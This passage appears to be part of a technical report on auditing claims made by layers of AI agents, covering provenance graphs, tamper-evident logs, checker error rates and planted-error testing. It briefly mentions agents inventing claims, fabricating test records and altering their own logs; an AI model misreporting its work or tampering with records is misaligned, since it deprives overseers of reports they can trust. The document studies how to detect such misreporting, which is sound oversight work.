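If one worker has made a false claim, a second worker on the same item gets it right with probability $(1-p)(1-\rho)$. With an error rate $p$ of 1% and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, this is 49.5%. A second worker is therefore about half as likely to expose an error as a deep check by a person who never makes mistakes, but may cost far less.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 leaf claims are false and a person has 500 minutes, enough for 50 deep checks. The second workers also have an error rate of 1%, and two workers who are both wrong always give the same answer. In another 2% of duplicated claims, the reports differ for a harmless reason. The person spends ten minutes settling each disagreement and uses the remaining time for random deep checks. The last three columns show how many of the ten false claims this finds on average:

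| Claims given to a second worker | Extra workers | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

The extra workers are worthwhile only if their price is low enough. If the person's time costs $1 a minute, a deep check costs $10. At a correlation of 0.5, duplicating a claim finds more errors per dollar than a deep check if the second worker costs less than about $4.65 per claim. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about $0.77. Both limits allow for the cost of settling disagreements.

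Overlap can become impractical when harmless differences are common. If they affected 10% of claims instead of 2%, duplicating all 1,000 claims would create about 100 false alarms, which would take 1,000 minutes to settle, twice the time available. Overlap therefore suits claims with exact answers, such as test results and file counts, much better than descriptions or opinions. If 10% of the workers' claims were false, the company would hardly need overlap to discover a problem, because 50 deep checks would find about five false claims.

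A reasonable plan is to duplicate claims that take little work to repeat and have exact answers, using a different model or tool for the second worker where possible. The person should still deep-check some claims on which both workers agree, since comparing the reports can't reveal a shared wrong answer. At a correlation of 0.5, duplicating every claim leaves time for about 20 such checks. Even if all 20 find no errors, up to 14% of the agreed claims could be false at the 95% confidence level, so the company needs to combine results from several releases to learn how often its workers agree on a wrong answer.

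## Tracing a claim back to the record of the work

Two workers can agree because they both used the same broken tool. Comparing their reports won't reveal this, but a record of where each claim came from might. Such a record also connects a sentence in the final report to the test run or file behind it, so the checker doesn't have to work out which of the 200 workers did the job.

### What a provenance graph contains

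An *execution-provenance graph* maps what happened in an agent run. Its nodes are reports, the claims in them, tool calls, tool results, and data such as files, and its edges are the links between them. An ordinary log often records a command and its output in one entry. Wang and colleagues split such an entry into two nodes because the tool call is an event, with an actor and a time, while the result is content that a checker can compare with other content.

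They define nine types of link, of which four matter most for checking a report. A *Use* link shows that a step received some data, and a *Generate* link shows that a step produced something. A *Derive* link joins two pieces of content when an agent made one by transforming the other, for example by summarising it. A *Support* link means that one piece of content, taken as given, justifies another to a standard fixed in advance. The software that runs the agents can record Use and Generate links, but a Support link always requires judgment.

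A worker may open a file and then write a claim without using anything in the file, so the order of events in a log does not prove that one led to the other. Readers also tend to take a line in a diagram as evidence of cause. *ExecWeave* (2026), a system that connects agents' tool calls to the operating-system processes behind them, therefore keeps the observations that support each connection and labels the connections it only inferred.

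### One claim through three layers

In the release example, the final report might state that all 160 tests of the checkout system pass. The graph would connect that sentence to the work as follows:

| Layer | Content | Links down to |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | "All 160 checkout tests pass" | one intermediate claim |
| Intermediate report | "All four checkout test suites pass" | four worker claims |
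| Worker reports | "All 48 payment tests pass"; "All 52 cart tests pass"; "All 36 currency tests pass"; "No failures among the 24 refund tests" | one tool result each |
| Traces | 48 passed; 52 passed; 36 passed; 21 passed and 3 skipped | the commands and the software version |

The checker starts at the top sentence and follows the Derive links down to the four worker claims, then to the four tool results. A Generate link connects each result to the command that produced it, and a Use link connects the command to the software version it tested. All four commands ran on the release version. But three refund tests never ran, so only 157 tests passed and the final claim is false.

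No agent made a glaring mistake. The worker correctly wrote that no refund test had failed, the intermediate agent took this to mean the suite had passed, and the lead agent added up the tests. Each statement reasonably supports the one above it, but the refund result doesn't support the top sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore define Support as non-transitive, meaning A may not support C even if A supports B and B supports C. Derive links are transitive, so software can follow them from top to bottom and propose the record at the end as a "candidate" for support. The checker then has to compare that record directly with the top sentence, because approving each step separately would miss the error.

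In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) found similar drift in simulated companies whose AI agents pass work to one another. In one run, a finance manager personally leaned towards supporting an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. A summary dropped that caveat, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved. Across 150 runs of this workflow, 38 final emails misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The first summary gave the wrong decision status in 2% of cases, but the database entry that followed did so in 29%. If each hand-off has its own node, a checker can see where such an error entered.

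The checkout claim is true only if all four of its sources are. Other merged claims use several sources to add confidence. Suppose the final report includes the claim that two workers separately found no leaked passwords. If both paths end at the same scan result, there was only one scan. Ma and colleagues list this problem, "false corroboration from shared provenance", among 13 risks, but their experiments don't measure how often it occurs. If the workers instead ran the same faulty scanner separately, the graph would show two results, and it would reveal their common source of error only if it also recorded which scanner each worker used.

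The final report might also claim, with no link to any other node, that the checkout system handled peak load without errors. The lead agent may have invented the claim, or a worker may have run a load test through a tool that the tracing software doesn't cover. The checker can search the traces for a load test. If the traces contain one, the missing link is a fault in the graph. If they don't, and they cover every tool that could have run one, the company has no reason to rely on the claim, even though it might be true.

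### Building the graph

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that builds such a graph alongside a working agent, without asking the agent to report on itself. The system copies the session transcript, and ordinary software converts the copy into trace records that point back to the original. The software also notes any missing or unrecognised rows. A language model then groups the records into pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and groups those into phases, such as inspection or validation. It adds labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow these links from the final claim down to the underlying files and outputs, and open them.

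In one of two case studies, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how the library handles missing nodes, added a safeguard, and wrote and ran another test. The agent mentioned one passing run in its final status, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. A reviewer could therefore see whether there was any evidence for the claim of success and how much the claim covered.

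The lower part of this graph is more reliable than the upper part. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's groupings and links can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and they present the graph as an aid to reading the records. They give no accuracy figures, and their case studies follow individual sessions, not several layers of agents. The software that captures events during a session may also miss some tool calls, so they reconstruct what happened from the full transcript.

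Nobody yet has a good way to measure the accuracy of these graphs. *AgentTrails* (2026), which reconstructs the dependencies between tool calls from ordinary logs, notes that there are no benchmarks with known answers for provenance quality. Part of the difficulty, according to Wang and colleagues, is that two careful people can draw different graphs of the same run, for instance because they disagree about whether a passage that the agent received but didn't need counts as a dependency. Measuring how complete a trace is requires knowing what it left out, which is practical only in a test where a second system records everything.

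More detailed logs wouldn't solve this. Even a complete log doesn't contain the judgment that a result supports a claim. It also can't show that a result changed an agent's decision. To test that, someone would have to rerun the step without the result. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend recording each step but not each token, and spending the rest of the budget on making steps possible to rerun and on a written standard for judging whether a result supports a claim.

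### Citations that software can follow

A simpler option is to require every finding to cite the recorded steps behind it. Ma and colleagues tested this with an AI auditor that looked for failures in 100 recorded runs of their simulated companies, 44 of which contained a planted failure. The auditor had to use a fixed format to name the hand-off where the failure arose, describe its effect and cite specific steps in the record. Software then checked whether each citation was *resolvable*, meaning it pointed to a step that exists.

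With this format, 80 of the auditor's 81 findings had resolvable citations. When the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received a simple prompt and reported in free text, only 42 of its 87 findings had them. The two versions found almost the same number of planted failures, 44 and 43, so the format mainly made the findings easier to check.

The format worked better with some models than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 produced resolvable citations for 98% and 96% of their findings, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning did so for only 75% and found 18 of the 44 planted failures. Each of these figures comes from one pass over the 100 runs. In a further test on 100 recordings that other researchers had collected from seven agent systems, GPT-5.6 Sol reported 29 findings, and all 95 pieces of evidence it cited were resolvable. A common finding was that an agent had presented an earlier agent's uncertain claim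 as established fact.

A citation can resolve to a real record and still not support the finding. In the checkout example, every link leads to a real test result, but the top claim is false. Ma and colleagues use software to check that citations resolve, then separately assess whether the cited steps establish the failure. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary claims. A source is "cited" if the agent says it supports the claim, but the claim is "supported" only if someone else has judged that the source supports it. An agent can also leave out a source that would have proved its claim.

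### What links add to a random sample

The most direct benefit of links is that they make deep checks faster. If links cut the time for opening a trace from eight minutes to two, and verifying the claim still takes two, a reviewer can do 125 checks in 500 minutes instead of 50. With ten false claims among 1,000, the chance of catching at least one rises from 40% to 74%. The real saving could be smaller. When Ma and colleagues gave their AI auditor a map of the links between agents, tools and documents, it needed 21.9% less input text and still found all 44 planted failures, but nobody has measured how much time a person would save.

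Software can also check all 1,000 claims for missing or broken links. It can confirm that each claim leads to a record, that the right worker created the record during this task, and that the test ran on the release version. If a claim contains a number, the software can compare it with the tool's output. These checks would catch a worker who reported a test run that never happened, unless the worker could create a false record of it.

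If six of the ten false claims have no record behind them, these software tests find all six. The other four have records that look right, and 50 random checks of the remaining 994 claims have only a 19% chance of finding any of them. The checker should therefore spend that time judging whether the records support the claims, since the software has already tested whether the records exist. The software can also raise false alarms. If it loses 3% of the links, about 30 true claims will appear to have no evidence, and clearing them at ten minutes each will take five hours.

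Finally, the graph gives the checker a fuller list to sample from. It includes worker claims that an intermediate agent left out of its summary and tool results that no report mentions, which the checker needs to test for omissions. The list covers only the activity that the tracing software captured.

### Who could have changed the record

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could tamper with it without an auditor noticing:

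| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that an auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own narrative | None |
| 1 | Logs kept by the provider | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | Signed records in a log whose fingerprints an outside witness holds | Also later changes by the operator, host or provider |
| 3 | Records from attested execution | Also records that the provider fabricated before committing to them |

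In *attested execution*, the agent runs in a protected part of a computer, and the hardware signs a statement of which code and settings were loaded there. The records carry a signature that only this code could have made. An auditor can then rule out that someone wrote the records by hand, but the code could still have made a mistake. Someone who broke the hardware's protection could forge records without detection, even at grade 3.

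An audit's evidence has the same grade as the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If three of the four checkout results have grade 2 and the fourth is only a worker's description of what it saw, the conclusion that all the tests pass has grade 0. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, an agent checks invoices and an operator later rewrites its log. Even a fully independent auditor can't detect the change from evidence at grade 0 or 1. This follows from how Ghanem and Al-Bander define the grades, and they haven't tested it on real audits.

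Logs are grade 1 evidence if the company keeps them where its workers can't change them, and only grade 0 if the workers can alter them, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Grade 1 may be enough for a company looking for faults in its own agents. A customer who has to trust the company's release report has more reason to ask for grade 2, because the company could have changed the logs before showing them.

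### Hash commitments and Merkle trees

Grade 2 depends on hashes, the short fingerprints of data that a referee compares when two runs of a program disagree. To make a *hash commitment*, the company computes the hash of a record and gives it to an outside witness. Later the company shows the record to a checker, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the record hasn't changed since the witness received the hash, because finding a different record with the same hash is infeasible. The hash need not reveal the record, but if the record could only be "pass" or "fail", anyone could compute both hashes and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the record before hashing it.

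A *Merkle tree* lets the company commit to many records with one hash. The company hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the *root*, remains. For four records with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$,

$$h_{12}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\,\|\,h_4),\qquad R=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34}),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ means that two hashes are joined end to end, and $R$ is the root. The witness needs to keep only $R$. To prove that the third record belongs to the tree, the company shows the record together with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The checker hashes the record, combines the result with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the outcome with $R$.

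This is an *inclusion proof*. It requires one extra hash for each level of the tree, so 11 hashes are enough for a log of 2,000 test runs and 20 for a million. The checker can verify the records in a sample without downloading the rest of the log. As the log grows, the company gives the witness new roots. A *consistency proof* shows that a new root covers all the earlier records, unchanged and in the same order, with any additions at the end. Ghanem and Al-Bander take this design from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The outside witness matters because a company with the only copy of the root could change a record, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original.

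A commitment protects a record only from the moment the witness receives the root. If the company sends a root every hour, someone could change a record for up to an hour after the agent created it. The witness must also have the root before the checker selects any claims, or someone could alter only the records the checker asks for.

None of this ensures that a record is true. If a worker writes "48 tests passed" into a file without running any tests, the company can still produce a valid inclusion proof for that file. The proof also can't show that the worker recorded everything it did. If someone removes a record after the commitment, the removal can be detected because the company can no longer produce the data for that position in the tree. Wang and colleagues suggest that committing only to a trace's structure (its nodes, links and order) might be enough to detect deletions and reordering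 without disclosing confidential content. They add that protecting a trace against changes doesn't show whether a Support link is correct.

### What the record covers

An unaltered record can still be misleading if it covers only part of the data. Suppose a worker opens a 20-megabyte error log with a tool that returns only the first 8 megabytes. The worker finds no payment failures and reports that the log contains none. The company can hash the tool's output and have it signed to prove that nobody changed it, but the failures are in the 12 megabytes that the worker never received.

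Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements of this problem by Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company that examined its own records. Hillier had to exclude 82 of 3,413 public addresses because the software might have read them only in part. For 74 of these, it had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. Comparing only page lengths would also have missed most of the changes, since 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between two readings stayed the same length.

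Ghanem and Al-Bander, following Hillier, ask that every record a conclusion depends on have a *declared scope*, which states whether the reading finished, which set of items it came from, and what it excluded and why. They keep scope separate from the grade because a record's completeness doesn't determine how well it is protected against alteration. A record without a declared scope can support conclusions only about the part that the agent observed. The auditor also reports what share of the important records have a declared scope.

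In the release example, the file-reading tool would be a safer source for the scope than the worker. The tool can record each file's size and the number of bytes it returned, and software can then check every claim of a complete review against those figures. It would flag the worker's statement about the error log because the tool did not return 12 of the log's 20 megabytes. The figures show only what the tool delivered, so they can't rule out that the worker missed a defect in a file it received in full.

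## How reliably the checker recognises a false report

A complete and unaltered record only helps if the checker reads it correctly. The detection rates for random checks apply only to a perfect checker, but real checkers miss some false claims and flag some true ones. The *sensitivity*, $s$, is the probability that a checker recognises a false claim that it examines. The *false-flag rate*, $r$, is the probability that it marks a true claim as false. Both are measurable and depend on what the checker reads.

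### Missed errors

A check now succeeds only if the sampled claim is false, which has probability $f$, and the checker recognises it. The detection rate for $n$ checks becomes approximately

$$d\approx 1-(1-fs)^n.$$

When 5% of the 1,000 claims in the release example are false, 57 perfect checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a sensitivity of 0.6, each check has a 3% chance of finding a false claim, and the detection rate falls to $1-0.97^{57}$, or about 82%. Getting back to 95% takes 99 checks, which at ten minutes each is 16.5 hours instead of 9.5. The upper bound on the prevalence of false claims after 50 clean checks also rises, from 6% to about 10%.

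More checks can't always make up for low sensitivity. If only one of the 1,000 claims is false, a checker who examines all of them has only a 60% chance of finding it.

The formula also assumes that the checker has the same, independent chance of recognising each false claim. Suppose it recognises every false test result but never an overstated claim about coverage. A report whose false claims all concern coverage will then pass, however many of them the checker examines. If 60% of faulty reports contain only errors that the checker recognises and 40% contain only errors that it doesn't, 57 checks will catch about 57% of faulty reports, not the 82% that the formula predicts. A company therefore needs to know the checker's sensitivity to each kind of error as well as the average.

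### False flags

A checker with a false-flag rate of 3% will flag at least one of 57 true claims 82% of the time. If the company rejected a report at the first flag, it would reject most reports that contain no errors, so someone has to confirm a flag before it counts as a finding.

The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{sf}{sf+r(1-f)}.$$

Epidemiologists call the share of a test's positive results that are correct its *positive predictive value*, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula. When false claims are rare, even a small false-flag rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of AI agents working with simulated medical files and asked six AI judges to find them. Only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct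 if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% would be if 5% did.

Some models have far higher false-flag rates. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models 114 pairs of chip-design modules, one correct and one faulty, and had them judge each module separately against its specification. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules that the models rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. The table applies some of these rates to a release report with 10 false claims among 1,000:

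| Model | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.6 | 17 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.9 | 52 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.6 | 287 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8 | 582 | 2% |

Reviewing chip designs is a different task from checking a worker's claims, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. They show that a checker can be useful even when most of its flags are false. A person could go through the 27 flags in the first row in four and a half hours and would find nine or ten false claims, while 50 random deep checks take over eight hours and have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one. The 296 flags from GPT-5.4 would take 49 hours. All four models have nearly the same sensitivity, so whether the company has time to review their flags depends on the false-flag rate.

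### Correcting an estimated prevalence

The share of claims that a checker flags is a poor estimate of the share that are false. If $q$ is the share flagged, then

$$q=sf+r(1-f),$$

because the flags consist of recognised false claims and wrongly flagged true ones. Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\hat f=\frac{q-r}{s-r}.$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it for medical studies, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. Suppose an AI checker with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-flag rate of 3% flags 71 of the 1,000 claims, or 7.1%. The corrected prevalence is $(0.071-0.03)/(0.85-0.03)$, or 5%.

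The correction is accurate only if the two rates it uses are accurate. If the company estimated the false-flag rate from 100 true claims, three of which the checker flagged, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The corrected prevalence could then be anything from zero to 7.7%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes this problem for a film catalogue with only three examples of one kind. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

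The estimate can also be negative when the checker flags a smaller share of claims than its false-flag rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier with a false-flag rate of 3.2% and sets the corrected figure to zero when the classifier flags less than that. If the sensitivity is close to the false-flag rate, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the estimate (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

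No formula can correct the results of a checker that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for that batch is zero or less, whatever the gate's sensitivity.

Another method doesn't require separate estimates of the two error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version called PPI++. In the release example, an AI checker examines all 1,000 claims and a person deep-checks a random sample of them. The estimate is

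$$\hat f=\bar y+\lambda\,(q-q_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of the sample that the person found false, $q$ and $q_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares that the AI flagged in the whole list and in the sample, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the method chooses to reduce the variance. Suppose the person finds 6% of 200 claims false, and the AI flagged 8% of those 200 but 7.1% of the whole list. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 5.1%. The AI's flags show that the sample contained slightly more suspicious claims than the list as a whole, and the method adjusts for this. It relies on the person's verdicts being right.

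### Auditors that repeat the agents' conclusions

An auditor that reads only reports may adopt the mistakes in them. Arslan measured this in a simulated supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. A different agent handled each step and filed a report without seeing the others' reports. Each agent could raise an alarm in its report and name the step where it thought the problem began. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted other figures or a missing document, and made a matching version of each case with no defect.

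The agents in a chain all ran on GPT-4.1 mini or all on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the main auditor ran on a third model, Qwen3-30B. The auditor had to name the step where the defect entered. For the same cases, it read either the filed reports, along with the initial documentation, or the raw documentation of the process. In a further version, Arslan deleted one clause from each report, "Suspected origin: step N", and changed nothing else. The table shows how often the auditor was right:

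| Agents' model | Did any agent name the true origin? | Reports as filed | Reports without the clause | Raw documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

Guessing among the five possible steps would be right 20% of the time. When no agent had named the true origin, the auditor did far worse because it followed the agents. In 94% of these cases in the GPT-4.1 mini chains, it chose a step that some agent had named, compared with only 3% after the clause was deleted. Deleting the clause closed only part of the gap between the reports and the raw documentation, so the reports had also lost other useful information.

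The deletion lowered the auditor's accuracy when an agent had named the true origin, because it removed a correct hint. In those cases, accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points for the GPT-4.1 mini chains.

Arslan ruled out some simpler explanations for the auditor's higher accuracy without the clause. The auditor less often declined to name a step, so it didn't become more accurate by skipping hard cases. Running both versions again in a single shuffled batch gave almost the same results. In the Claude Haiku chains, part of the gain came from reports that named the true step or company elsewhere in the text. Without those cases, the gain fell from 26.7 to 20.1 points.

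More capable auditors had the same problem. Arslan repeated the test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and deleting the clause raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39 points where the agents were wrong. On the GPT-4.1 mini chains, GPT-5 improved from 5.0% to 28.1%, which is less than the smaller Qwen model achieved. Where the agents were right, deleting the clause lowered the two auditors' accuracy by 17.5 and 30 points on those chains, but the drop on the Claude Haiku chains was too small to distinguish from zero.

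Arslan also built a simulated software pipeline in which six vendors handle the steps from receiving the source code to release. Deleting the clause raised accuracy when the agents were wrong, from 6.8% to 54.5% for one agent model and from 11.5% to 72.6% for the other, and did not detectably lower it when they were right.

The auditor hardly ever raised a problem that the agents hadn't. It made no accusations in the 7,996 defect-free cases where no agent had raised one. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of cases for the GPT-4.1 mini chains and 62.6% for the Claude Haiku chains.

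Arslan had set out to test something else. The registered hypothesis was that telling agents they shared responsibility for raising problems would make them raise fewer, and that this effect would grow as more companies divided the six steps between them. The data didn't support it for either model. Arslan had planned to compare reports with documentation as a descriptive analysis, but the reports the auditor received differed from the registered plan. The split by whether an agent had named the true origin was exploratory, as was the original deletion of the clause.

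Arslan fixed the protocols for the stronger auditors and the software pipeline before collecting those data. The results agreed with the first result, and this agreement is therefore better evidence than the first result alone, although every case was simulated.

### When to look at the evidence first

Whether hiding the agents' conclusions helps depends on how often they are wrong. If the probability of a wrong conclusion is $w$, the average change in accuracy is

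$$\Delta=w\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}+(1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{right}}.$$

In Arslan's GPT-4.1 mini chains, hiding the conclusions gained 41.2 points when they were wrong and lost 14.7 when they were right, so it helps overall if they are wrong more than 26% of the time. The threshold for the Claude Haiku chains is about 25%. In 27% of the Claude Haiku cases that Arslan split this way, no agent named the true origin, and deleting the clause left the auditor's overall accuracy almost unchanged. In the software pipeline, where the loss was close to zero, hiding the conclusions would help even if they were rarely wrong.

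A company can estimate how often its agents' conclusions are wrong by deep-checking a sample. If more than about a quarter are wrong, or if the company doesn't know how many are, the checker should examine the evidence before reading the conclusion. If the conclusions are usually right and the evidence is hard to interpret, hiding the conclusions loses useful information. The threshold of a quarter is based on an auditor's task of locating known defects, so it is only a starting point for other checks.

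To check a single claim, the checker can first answer a neutral question from the record. For example, it could count how many payment tests ran and how many passed before reading the worker's claim that all 48 passed, then investigate any difference. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields so that a system can withhold the conclusions from an auditor, but didn't test showing the auditor the conclusions afterwards.

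Ghafouri's experiment supports giving the checker evidence rather than the agent's explanations. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of correct runs and couldn't distinguish them from faulty runs with the same answer. They did much better when they also saw the agent's actions and the responses from the medical database. Adding the agent's written reasoning did not improve their overall performance further, and it lowered detection of misreported medical values by 18 percentage points.

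A checker can also be more accurate if it reasons before it gives a verdict. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to trace the logic and write down its reasons first, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Across three models, asking for the same reasoning after the verdict didn't help.

### Measuring a checker with planted errors

The company can test its checker with claims that a person has already verified. It alters copies of some of them, for example by changing 47 passed tests to 48, and mixes the altered and original claims into ordinary work without telling the checker. The share of altered claims that the checker flags is its sensitivity, and the share of original claims that it flags is its false-flag rate.

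Planted errors are useful because a checker's real misses are hard to find. If 10 of the 1,000 claims are false and an AI checker recognises 85% of false claims, it misses one or two, leaving them among more than 950 unflagged claims. A person who deep-checks 100 of those will usually find none. The company knows where it planted errors, so it can see which ones the checker missed.

Estimating a checker's sensitivity takes a fair number of planted errors. If the checker catches 12 of 20, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If it catches 85 of 100, the range is about 76% to 91%. The planted errors should also cover each kind that matters, including omissions.

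Testing the checker on the originals as well shows whether it is reacting to the error or would have flagged the claim anyway. Ghafouri therefore scored each judge by how much more often it flagged faulty runs than their correct originals. This difference is $s-r$, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *EngTrace* (2025), which tests judges on engineering calculations, counts an error as caught only if the judge flags the altered step but not the original version of that step.

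An unaltered claim can still be false, so the original claims need careful checking. When Ma and colleagues tested AI auditors on their simulated companies, GPT-5.6 Sol reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs that lacked the target failure. It would be a mistake to count all of these as false flags, because when the researchers reviewed 30 findings that went beyond the target failures in a later set of runs, they classed 28 as other risks or operational faults.

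The supposed errors also need checking. Mahmud found that six of 120 "buggy" chip modules worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared two faulty versions of each of 42 designs, one with a real bug written by an AI model and one with a small automatic change. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that an automatic change leaves one visibly odd symbol, while a model's own bug is in code that it wrote to look right.

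*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much larger gap for software review. The models it tested scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bugs found with the share of warnings that were correct. But the planted bugs were small and familiar, and the real ones came from different code, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to planting. Mahmud's comparison is more reliable because it used the same designs.

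In *CORRECT* (2025), however, human labellers could hardly tell planted errors in records of multi-agent systems from real ones, and mistook 47.1% of the planted errors for real. This shows that planted errors can look realistic, but not that they are as hard to detect as real ones. A company can narrow the gap in difficulty by copying the kinds of error that its own deep checks have found, but it should still treat sensitivity to planted errors as an optimistic estimate of sensitivity to real ones.

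### Blind re-checks

A second person can also repeat some of the checks. The sample should include claims that the first checker passed, since re-checking only the flagged ones reveals no misses. The second person shouldn't see the first verdicts, which may influence theirs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this weakness in its own data, as its human labellers used a form that displayed the AI judge's verdict.

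In the study of the ordering agent, two people separately reviewed 80 conversations. They agreed on 90% of them, mainly because most had no defect. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed.

Each reviewer's findings can serve as a rough test of the other. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 9 defects, an estimated sensitivity of 89%, and the second found 8 of the first's 15, or 53%. These estimates will be too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same subtle defects, much as models share some errors.

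### What people, models and software miss

People are the most expensive checkers, and expertise doesn't make them reliable. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the test claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of the claims with planted errors. Checking one claim in such a report can take hours, compared with the ten minutes assumed in the release example.

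The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of settling disputes between the existing verdicts and those of increasingly capable AI agents. Each agent had to present evidence, which the specialists compared with the reasons for the existing verdict. Part of the improvement may come from rechecking the same claims, but the result suggests that people do better when they weigh opposing arguments backed by evidence than when they search alone. Arslan's auditor, by contrast, received conclusions with little evidence against them.

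AI checkers cost less per claim, so a company can run them on every claim. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Ghafouri found that small models reviewed code as well as mid-sized ones at a third of the cost, although larger models did better within two of the model families tested. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much. When Mahmud took a majority vote over five answers from each of three models, accuracy didn't improve, because more than 90% of modules received the same verdict all five times.

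Software that applies fixed rules is the cheapest to run and gives the same answer each time, but it checks only what someone has written a rule for. Ghafouri compared such software with the AI judges on the same planted errors. The judges saw the complete run, and the table shows how often each method caught some of the errors:

| Planted error | Rule-based software | Average AI judge | Majority of six judges |
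|---|---|---|---|
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Agent reports an order it never submitted | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Agent skips a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong medical code | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All eight kinds tested | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The rule-based software and the judges missed different errors, so together they caught 97% of the errors. But the correct runs in this experiment had all passed the software first, so the results don't show how often it would raise false flags elsewhere.

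The first row matters most for checking reports, because it describes a plain mismatch between a report and its record. The judges were worst at catching this, and taking a majority vote made the results worse. In a review of 40 runs that judges had wrongly passed, the judges acknowledged the mismatch in nine explanations but still called the run safe. A company could avoid some of these misses by telling its AI checker to flag every mismatch and letting a person decide which ones matter.

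A checker may also notice a problem without this leading to any action. In 125 of 220 conversations, the AI judge in the ordering system wrote a note about a suspected bug, but the gate that could block a release was triggered only by crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A test with planted errors should therefore track each error through to the final decision.

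Every kind of checker has trouble catching omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI review systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems combined found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. Litvak didn't count false flags, so the combined list might take a long time to verify. Software can catch an omission if it has a list of what should be there. In Ghafouri's experiment, the rule-based checker caught all 38 skipped laboratory checks, while the benchmark's original grader, which had no rule for them, passed all 38.

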